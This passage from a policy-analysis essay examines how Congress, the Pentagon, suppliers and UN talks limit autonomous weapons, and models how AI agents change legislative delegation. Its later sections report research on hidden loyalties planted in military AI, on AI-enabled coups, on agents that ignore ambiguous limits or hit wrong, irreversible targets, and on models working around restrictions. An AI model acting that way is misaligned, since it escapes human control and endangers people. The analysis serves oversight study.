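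The directive should not count as evidence for the consent prediction, because no rival parties bargained over it and the department could have chosen a stricter phrase without asking Congress. The phrase probably had to be loose because a single rule covered missiles, ship defences and drones. It has remained through three changes of president, which suggests that each administration found it convenient.

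Even the list of weapons that such a rule should cover is in dispute. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and two Senate bills from 2026, both on GovInfo, cover different sets of weapons. Senator Adam Schiff's bill covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention, while the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act covers weapons that can "select and engage" them. If the drone boat picks out the unlit vessel by itself but waits for a sailor to fire, it falls under Schiff's definition but probably not the other, because Schiff's uses "or" where the other uses "and".

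### What Congress enacted for fiscal 2025 and 2026

Congress sets most defence policy in an annual authorization act. It has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members treat the act as a bill that must pass and try to attach their own proposals to it.

Congress wrote the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 while Republicans held the House and Democrats held the Senate and the presidency. The act requires yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Defense Department approves and deploys. It also makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The reporting requirement gives Congress information without restricting the department's choices. The nuclear policy is a vague limit at most, since it doesn't prohibit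 any particular system.

In 2023 a bipartisan group in Congress, including Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, had proposed a stricter rule that would have banned spending on nuclear launches by autonomous systems without "meaningful human control." The ban would have been binding, although the word "meaningful" would also have been open to dispute.

Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and the White House when President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act on December 18, 2025. Among the act's notable AI provisions, the research institute LawAI lists a requirement that the Defense Department tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons. The act also created a steering committee, led by the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to prepare the department for advanced AI.

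Congress was much more exact about suppliers. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the act bans the department from using or acquiring AI systems from companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A purchasing officer can apply that rule without having to interpret it. Both parties distrust those four governments, so they could easily agree on a precise limit.

A split legislature and a unified government thus produced similar rules on autonomous weapons. Two acts are too few to rule out an effect of party control, but they give no sign of a large one. Members may not have known enough yet to write limits, in which case requesting reports was a sensible first step.

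### The House draft for fiscal 2027

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed requiring the department to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, within a year. Its draft, section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, goes beyond the directive by also covering AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, such as software that proposes targets to a human planner.

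The content of the policies is defined much more loosely than their scope. The new policies must include "appropriate and operationally responsive" requirements for approving systems, and "realistic and combat-effective" requirements for operators to intervene or override them. An official could cite this wording to defend a strong override, or to argue that one would slow the weapon down too much to be realistic. The policies must also be consistent with "applicable Department policies," which the department writes.

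The section never uses the phrase "human judgment" and mentions human involvement only as one of several factors for sorting systems into categories. If Congress enacted this section alone, the department would have to rewrite the directive and could drop its best-known requirement.

The duties to inform Congress are far more definite. The department would have to send a progress report within 180 days, brief the committees within 30 days of finishing, and then report at least twice a year until the end of 2032. These duties would make the section look more restrictive on Epstein and O'Halloran's index, even though they would not prevent the use of any weapon.

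Section 1512 of the draft also sets the objective of putting new AI systems on the department's central computing platforms within 30 days of their public release. Those platforms serve offices as well as combat units, so the deadline does not directly concern weapons. Still, the drafters set a numerical target for adopting AI but used adjectives to describe how carefully the department should let it influence force.

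### The Senate draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on June 10. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The department would have to "ensure personnel exercise" that judgment, whereas the directive requires only a design that allows it. The crew that never looked at the screen might comply with the directive but would have trouble complying with the Senate text.

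The committee did not define "appropriate." It did list things that a system must have.

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | House draft, section 1513 | Senate committee draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment over force | Vague limit on design | Silence | Vague limit on design and use |
| Stopping a weapon | Detailed in part: break off or ask if it cannot finish within the intended time and area | Vague limit: "realistic and combat-effective" overrides | Detailed limit: a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe for manual control |
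| Records of why it chose a target | General requirement that relevant staff can audit the technology | Vague limit: "appropriate" auditability | Detailed limit: keep the data and logic behind target selection |
| Nuclear launch | Silence | Silence | Detailed limit: no AI decision to launch or detonate |

The detailed requirements make the vague one easier to enforce, because an investigator who has the drone boat's targeting data can at least see what the officer knew and when the officer could have stopped the boat. But the equipment requirements do not specify whether the officer may sleep while the boat is operating.

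The committee also assigned the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments." The administration had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. If nobody can afford to run the tests, a limit that depends on them will weaken, however it is worded.

The nuclear clause is the tightest in any of these texts. It would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon," without disputable qualifiers such as "meaningful" or "appropriate." But AI could still analyse radar data, report that an attack was under way and recommend a response, so long as a person made the decision.

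### What bargaining removed

Much of the Senate text began as a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It also took large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's part in adding a provision to keep lethal force under human authority. The Republican majority accepted the Democrats' language in its base text, before members began amending it.

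The committee's draft left out a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier. Its protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in other Democrats' bills. It also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies and largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons. The draft allowed Democrats to say they had put human judgment into law and Republicans to say they had backed rapid adoption. In the same week, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported that the president had ordered the armed forces to speed up their use of AI.

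The result looks like a compromise between parties, yet government was unified by the usual definition. Senate rules help to explain this. Opponents can hold up most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed, and neither party had 60 seats, so the minority party was still a veto player. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a vote to take up the bill failed on July 14, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against.

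Distrust did not follow party lines exactly either. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interprets both chambers' bills as efforts to check the Pentagon's policy power after disputes over the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. Support for the bill in the Senate committee also narrowed, from a 26–1 vote the year before to 18–9, Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

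The House committee released a final version of the bill on December 8, 2026 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) was then still awaiting introduction, so neither committee's proposals had legal force. If the Senate's clause on human judgment becomes law, the department will no longer be able to drop the phrase, but it will still decide what is appropriate. If the House section becomes law, the department will have a year to choose a new phrase.

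### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A company that supplies AI can also restrict what a force does with it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a contract with the Pentagon but would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use."

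Department officials replied that they had no plans for either forbidden use, but they objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces may do. The dispute was therefore largely about the department's discretion. An agent that does not intend to use a power now may still resist a limit on it, because it does not know whether it will want to use that power later.

Anthropic refused to back down. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate statute.

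A contract that permits "any lawful use" grants broad authority, and its limits depend on laws and policies outside the contract. No federal statute bans fully autonomous weapons. Where Congress has set no limit, the phrase lets the Pentagon do whatever its own policies permit, and those policies include a directive that it can rewrite.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. The part it published bars the use of its AI to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." OpenAI presented this clause as a limit, but read literally it might forbid very little, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, and American officials have long insisted that judgment does not mean control. A more generous reader would say that both sides plainly had the directive in mind. Both sides could sign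 the agreement without settling which reading was right.

Anthropic's two exceptions resembled the national caveats in Afghanistan, because the company could set them on its own and the Pentagon could respond by switching to a supplier with fewer restrictions. A supplier's limit binds a force only while the force has no good substitute or every good supplier insists on the same limit.

### The Geneva talks

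Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for 13 years under a treaty on conventional weapons. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft them, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

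Governments had avoided the same question in their earlier instructions to the experts. In 2023 they asked the experts to work on elements of "an instrument, without prejudging its nature." Supporters of a treaty could read "instrument" as a treaty, and opponents could read it as a declaration. This compromise wording is unusually frank, because the drafters stated in the text that they had not agreed on the instrument's nature.

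The draft that the experts discussed in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control," combining the human control that many governments and campaigners had asked for with the human judgment that the United States preferred. Read strictly, this is more demanding than either side's formula, since a force would need to show both. But under the "context-appropriate" standard, whoever assesses the context decides how much judgment and control is required, and in practice that will usually be the state using the weapon.

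The same draft mentioned more concrete measures, such as limits on the types of target and on how long and over what area a weapon operates. A detailed limit would be, for example, a rule that a drone boat may attack only military vessels, within two kilometres of the harbour, for six hours. The draft gave no such numbers, which may be unavoidable in a text that covers every kind of weapon. Individual states could set them for their own forces, as they did with their caveats.

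The Geneva process fits the consent prediction better than any American text does, but agreement has been slow. The main result so far is that there is no rule, and each government has kept the discretion its own law allowed.

### An understanding without a text

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

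China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That sentence concerns AI in general and does not mention military decisions. "Control" also means something different from "involved." A person who switches on a drone boat in the morning is involved in what it does that night, but few people would say that person controls it.

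After President Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, both governments affirmed in their written accounts of the meeting that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. The 2026 commitment, which remains oral, is broader and would affect weapons that both countries are building now.

An oral understanding may still restrain two leaders who expect to meet again. But it cannot serve as a mandate, because there is no wording for commanders to follow or outsiders to check. The meeting did not change the law on ordinary weapons for either country's armed forces.

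### A new command and a new Congress

The Autonomous Warfare Command has an approved mission but no statute of its own. Hegseth presented it on September 30, 2026, as what would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). The Senate committee had already included a similar body, called the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, in its June draft.

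Accounts of that draft differ on whether it permits or requires the command. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary describes the bill as "permitting" the command, as does Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The Arms Control Association describes a mandate to create it. The section's title in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), "Establishment of United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command," fits either account. Only permission would leave the administration free to drop the idea or build something smaller.

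The command's proposed duties include producing forces, joint training and doctrine, and using those forces in operations. Like the harbour mandate, which reads only "the patrol shall guard the harbour," this list sets out a job but no rules for when anyone may fire. Those rules would have to come from Directive 3000.09, the laws of war and orders from superiors.

The Senate can also influence the command without passing a law, because a four-star commander needs its consent. The new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, and the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, according to the memo that Vincent obtained. Opposition senators could use the confirmation to ask for promises about human judgment that they have not managed to put into law. A promise at a hearing binds only the nominee who makes it, but that nominee will be in charge when the command starts work.

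Democrats won both chambers in November, so a united opposition legislature will write the authorization act for fiscal 2028, the first that the new majority will draft from the start. With about 54 senators, Democrats will still need around six Republicans to bring a defence bill to a vote, as long as the Senate keeps its 60-vote rule. The president's allies will therefore have some say over the text before it reaches him, much as they would in a split legislature.

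Trump's veto may be weaker on the annual defense authorization act than on most other bills. In December 2020 he vetoed the act for fiscal 2021, partly because it would rename bases that honoured Confederate officers. The House voted 322 to 87 to override him and the Senate 81 to 13, with many Republicans voting to override. They were defending a large bill full of pay rises and local projects, and few voted mainly on the clause he disliked. A limit on autonomous weapons could survive the same way if enough Republicans accept it during drafting and then prefer the whole act to no act.

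## How an AI agent changes both mechanisms

Suppose the harbour legislature replaces its crews with unmanned boats, and software sets the width of the closed zone each night, classifies approaching vessels and fires. Experiments have tested how AI systems read unclear rules, but hardly any have tested how legislators write mandates for forces that such systems run. The effects on lawmakers described below are therefore inferred from the two models.

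### Whose bias the software has

In the distrust model, the agent's bias b follows the president, who appoints the commander. In civilian government that link has always been loose. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025) argues that the main limit on presidential control has been practical, since one person cannot supervise 400 agencies and nearly 3 million employees. Officials can delay an order, misread it or simply not know what the president wants. Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove this limit. The White House could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, run every memo through it, and use it to produce a presidential "opinion" on questions the president has never considered.

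In the model's terms, the agent's bias would move closer to the president's. Suppose the president's bias is 0.3, but a human commander's is 0.2 because naval training offsets some of it. The best cap is then 0.8, and the legislature's expected loss is 0.029. If software copies the president's bias exactly, the best cap falls to 0.7 and the expected loss rises to 0.054.

The change may be smaller in the armed forces, which already take orders from the president. Rozenshtein quotes Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would find the presidency frustrating because it would not be "a bit like the Army." But soldiers can refuse orders, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes their reluctance to obey illegal ones as a crucial check on power. Replacing soldiers with software loyal to one person would remove that check.

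DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, replies that the larger change will come from information flowing up to a single model that advises the president, rather than from copies of the president's views spreading down through the agencies. If so, the patrol's bias might stay the same while the president comes to know far more than Congress. Both accounts are forecasts, and both could be right.

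The software might instead have its developer's bias. Forethought describes an extreme case in which a company's chief executive has AI workers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which pass it on to later systems until it reaches military robots. There is evidence for a much milder effect. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve models from four companies on requests that set two values against each other. For most values, the models' priorities differed clearly by company. Anthropic's models favoured ethical responsibility, for example, while OpenAI's favoured efficiency.

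The bias may also be unintended. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government under military pressure buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. In some situations the robots obey an illegal order, though perhaps nobody decided that they should.

### When nobody knows the bias

When the direction of the software's bias is unknown, the legislature and the president can share a reason to write limits. Suppose the legislature wants a zone of width w and the president wants w + 0.3. The software is equally likely to choose w + 0.3 or w − 0.3 (no zone if that is below zero). The legislature's best limits are a minimum width of 0.3 and a maximum of 0.7.

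| Limits in the mandate | Legislature's expected loss | President's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.081 | 0.158 |
| Minimum of 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.108 |
| Minimum of 0.3 and maximum of 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.144 |

Here the president would rather have both limits than neither. A president who knew that the software would choose w + 0.3 would veto the maximum, as in the earlier example with a human commander. Both sides agree on the minimum because it protects them from software that makes the zone too narrow, but they still disagree about the maximum.

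The agreement depends on the president doubting that the software shares the presidential bias. If the president puts the chance that it does above about 58 percent, vetoing the full package becomes the better choice.

Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support strong safeguards from behind a "veil of ignorance," before they know who would benefit from a system without safeguards. The example supports this only for leaders who don't yet know. A president whose officials will train the software has much less to fear from it, and Forethought also expects leaders to press for systems that obey them. Rivals are therefore most likely to agree on limits before anyone has chosen the supplier or started the training.

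### Speed and what the legislature cannot foresee

Rozenshtein imagines that at 3:47 a.m. a foreign AI system probes the American power grid. US Cyber Command's software selects a counterattack in about a second, and within three minutes it has disrupted the attacker's military networks. The president learns of it at breakfast and congressional leaders later that day.

A legislature cannot predict such attacks in detail, so it must allow for a wider range of conditions, R. With a bias of 0.3, raising R from 1 to 1.5 widens the best range of choices from 0.4 to 0.9. Fast combat is therefore a strong argument for discretion, even when the legislature distrusts the president.

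Speed can also prevent legislators from using a compromise available for human patrols, which is to require the commander to ask an admiral before firing. If there is no time to ask, legislators must either grant the power to fire or withhold it. Whether there is time depends on the weapon. A boat at 30 knots takes just over a minute to cover a kilometre, which may be long enough for an admiral to answer. A missile at 300 metres per second takes about three seconds. A mandate could require approval for firing on boats and waive it for missiles, so the speed of some attacks does not justify a general power to fire without approval.

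Software could also reduce the legislature's ignorance. Before passing the law, legislators could have the software tested on thousands of recorded nights to see what it does, which they cannot do with a human commander. The results would help only if the software behaved on patrol as it did in the tests.

### Cheaper drafting and the same disagreements

AI tools can give a part-time legislature some of the drafting capacity it lacks. In the Medicaid study by Huber and colleagues, greater capacity added far more text when the legislature was united against the governor than when the parties split the chambers. If AI assistance works like better pay and more staff, it should mostly help legislatures united against the governor.

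An experiment in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what such tools can do. It used five rules for chatbot answers that a judge model read differently under twelve approaches to interpretation, most of them adapted from principles that courts use. A small language model then rewrote each rule to reduce the disagreement, measured by entropy, which is 0 when all twelve readings agree and 1 when they split evenly. Average entropy fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10.

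The clearer wording was not always neutral. One original rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the revision required only that answers not "promote or condone" them. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a party that had fought for a duty to oppose torture would see one. He et al. acknowledge that their method does not guarantee what the rule's author intended. A tool can easily find a precise text, but the parties still have to agree on which text to adopt.

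Such tools might even make compromise wording harder to use. When the stakes are unfavourable, the parties will take the harbour bet only if at least one of them is too optimistic about whose reading of "serious threat" will prevail. If both can run the phrase through the patrol's software on a thousand recorded encounters, they will see which reading the software applies and can no longer both be optimistic.

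AI could also weaken the president's bargaining position. In the model by Kartik and colleagues, Congress offers discretion because it does not know what the president will accept. Rozenshtein's presidential model could be trained on speeches and orders that are public, so Congress could train a model on them too. The better that model predicted what the president would accept, the less discretion Congress would need to offer. But a president who is bargaining has good reason to mislead in public, which could make the predictions less accurate.

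### How AI systems read unclear rules

Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models on more than 300,000 requests, and the models gave substantially different answers to over 70,000 of them. The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the company's published rules. All five failed on 0.7 percent of requests where the models mostly agreed, and on 9.7 percent where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the rules. For example, under one principle the models should "assume best intentions," which can conflict with the rules on dangerous information.

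The three AI judges, models from different companies, also disagreed about whether answers followed the rules. Any two of them agreed on only 68 to 77 percent of answers. One found a problem in 48 percent of the answers, while the others found one in about 36 percent. Most of these disagreements came from different readings of the rules rather than mistakes. The requests were designed to be difficult, so ordinary ones would cause less trouble, but a legislature that let an AI judge decide what "serious threat" means would still have to argue about which judge to use.

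He and colleagues found similar disagreement with simpler material when they asked five models whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The models usually interpreted the rules broadly, but this does not favour either party in the harbour, because a broad reading of "serious threat" allows more shots and a broad reading of a ban on firing allows fewer.

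Even a single model may not be consistent. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports that models' judgments about the ordinary meaning of legal language changed with the form of the question, and that some models gave nearly the same answer regardless of the case.

These studies asked models to answer questions or judge texts. Two studies from 2026 tested agents that carry out tasks, which is closer to what the patrol's software would do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 computing tasks, such as setting who may open a directory. It combined five models with four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. It stated the limits on the agents' actions in full, made them ambiguous, or left them out, but always scored the agents against the full limits. These three conditions correspond closely to three of the harbour mandates.

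| Limits in the instructions | Harbour equivalent | Runs that completed the task | Runs that obeyed the full limits | Runs that did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | Detailed limit | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous | Vague limit | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Left out | Silence | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agents kept working at nearly the same rate whatever they knew about the limits. In the last row, they could hardly obey a rule that nobody had given them. But a legislature that says nothing about firing may be relying on officers to follow custom and use ordinary caution, and these agents rarely limited themselves without being told to.

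The agents also rarely asked for clarification. Huang and colleagues estimated that giving the full instructions to every agent that asked would have raised compliance with ambiguous limits only from 46.6 to 50.8 percent, because so few asked.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied unclear targets, the problem that the unlit boat poses. They wrote 2,208 versions of 69 tasks in which an agent changes or deletes something on a computer system, and they turned off the step in which a person confirms each action. When the instruction named a unique target, 68 percent of the runs in which the agent acted did exactly what the user intended. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one," only 9 percent did, and 75 percent affected a wrong target.

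Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to a shared system and be irreversible (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent). An officer unsure about the boat, by contrast, would probably hesitate longer before sinking it than before hailing it.

None of this evidence comes from combat. Ji and colleagues used fairly small models, and a military developer would train its system for the job and test it at length. Still, the results give a party that wants restraint a good reason not to accept a vague limit in the hope that software will interpret it cautiously.

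### The developer as interpreter

When human crews patrol under the phrase "serious threat," its meaning develops over time as officers apply it differently and admirals issue guidance, and a court may eventually rule. Developers of the patrol's software need to settle how it will apply the phrase before the first night. If they train it on examples, someone has to label an unlit boat as a threat or not. If they give it only the phrase, how it classifies the boat depends on what the model learned earlier.

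Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe how a model gives a contested term one meaning and bypasses the people who would normally argue over its meaning. They warn that this moves power over meaning from publicly accountable interpreters to those who design and deploy the model. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. According to He and colleagues, courts have appeals, precedents and records of what lawmakers intended, while the training methods they examined have no comparable safeguards.

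Groll and O'Halloran describe a similar transfer in ordinary regulation, where agencies that rely on an industry's expertise may in effect "re-delegate" their rule-making power to it. A defence department that cannot train its own models would depend on its supplier in the same way, and the supplier's engineers might settle a question Congress had left to the secretary.

The developer does not necessarily have the final say, because the department can write its own instructions, supply its own examples or change suppliers, as the dispute with Anthropic showed. The company that builds the harness can also affect how the agent behaves. Ji and colleagues found that one model asked the user a question in 32 percent of runs with its own company's harness and in 11 percent with another.

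An opposition party should therefore care most about who approves the training examples and instructions. If the president's officials do, the party should expect the software to follow the president's reading of the law, as it would expect a human commander to. But that reading is already set in the software before deployment, so legislators could demand to see its decisions on a thousand test encounters and object before any boat left the harbour.

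Such openness would help oversight but spoil many compromises. A coalition held together by a vague word can split when a model fixes the word's meaning, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call "coalition fracture."

### Limits that the software may not follow

Detailed limits constrain an agent only if it follows them. Huang and colleagues found 98.7 percent compliance when limits were fully stated, which is encouraging, but agents could complete those tasks without breaking a rule. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when its models took unintended actions in tests and internal use, they had mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

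Failures would also be less independent than they are among human officers, because a fault in shared software could affect the whole fleet at once, while an officer who ignores a limit commands only one boat.

Legislators can require a safeguard outside the model. Ji and colleagues suggest that the operating system should intercept destructive commands regardless of the model's output. On a patrol boat, a separate device could keep the gun locked unless sensors had recorded incoming fire. A simple device can't check for a vaguer condition such as a "serious threat," so doubts about whether software will follow the law give legislators another reason to write detailed limits.

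The executive would still control the device. Rozenshtein warns that a president could read statutory limits narrowly or ignore them, that secrecy could hide the systems from oversight, and that a required human approval could become a formality. DiNapoli suggests that Congress could refuse to fund a presidential AI model unless it keeps records of its prompts and outputs. Congress could attach the same condition to funding for the boats.

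Forethought recommends some rules that software does not have to interpret. Under these rules, armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person would direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

### The unmanned patrol under three authorities

Suppose first that a united opposition legislature writes the mandate. With AI drafting help, it can quickly set a minimum and maximum width, allow boats to fire only at vessels that have fired first, and require logs. It has little reason to accept the phrase "serious threat," because the president's officials will supervise the training.

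Whether the president signs the bill depends on the law that would apply without it. Suppose the bill contains only the limits on width, and the president is 80 percent confident that the software will share the presidential bias. The president's expected loss is 0.101 with the limits and 0.063 without them. If existing law already allows the boats to operate, the president vetoes the bill. If existing law fixes the zone at 0.5 every night, the president's expected loss without a new law is 0.173, so the president signs. With only 50 percent confidence, the president would sign in both situations.

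A split legislature has more trouble drafting the statute. If the president's allies in one chamber expect the software to follow the president, they will try to delete the maximum width and the firing rule. When the patrol's funding is about to run out, the chambers may again settle on "only when necessary against a serious threat." But the opposition's chamber can no longer expect years of argument among officers and judges, so it should demand something in return, such as an expiry date or access to the test results.

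The chambers could also appoint a bipartisan commission, like the one for military bases, to label the training examples. The commission could decide in advance which of a thousand recorded boats were serious threats, though it could not command a patrol at night. It might deadlock over the same boats that divided the chambers, but it would have more time than legislators facing a funding deadline.

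In a consensus body, such as the three towns that guard a harbour together, the members are again likely to agree only on "necessary measures." If each town sends boats with its own software, it can add its own limits as settings, such as a ban on leaving the breakwater. These limits would be easy to write and check. The boats might still respond differently to the common order, with one firing at the unlit boat and another holding back.

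If the towns share one system, someone has to choose a single reading of "necessary measures" for every boat. The towns may then discover that they never agreed on one and keep the boats in port, or they may let the town that supplies the software choose. A town that fears the supplier's reading should insist on its own limits before joining, because it may not be able to change the software later.
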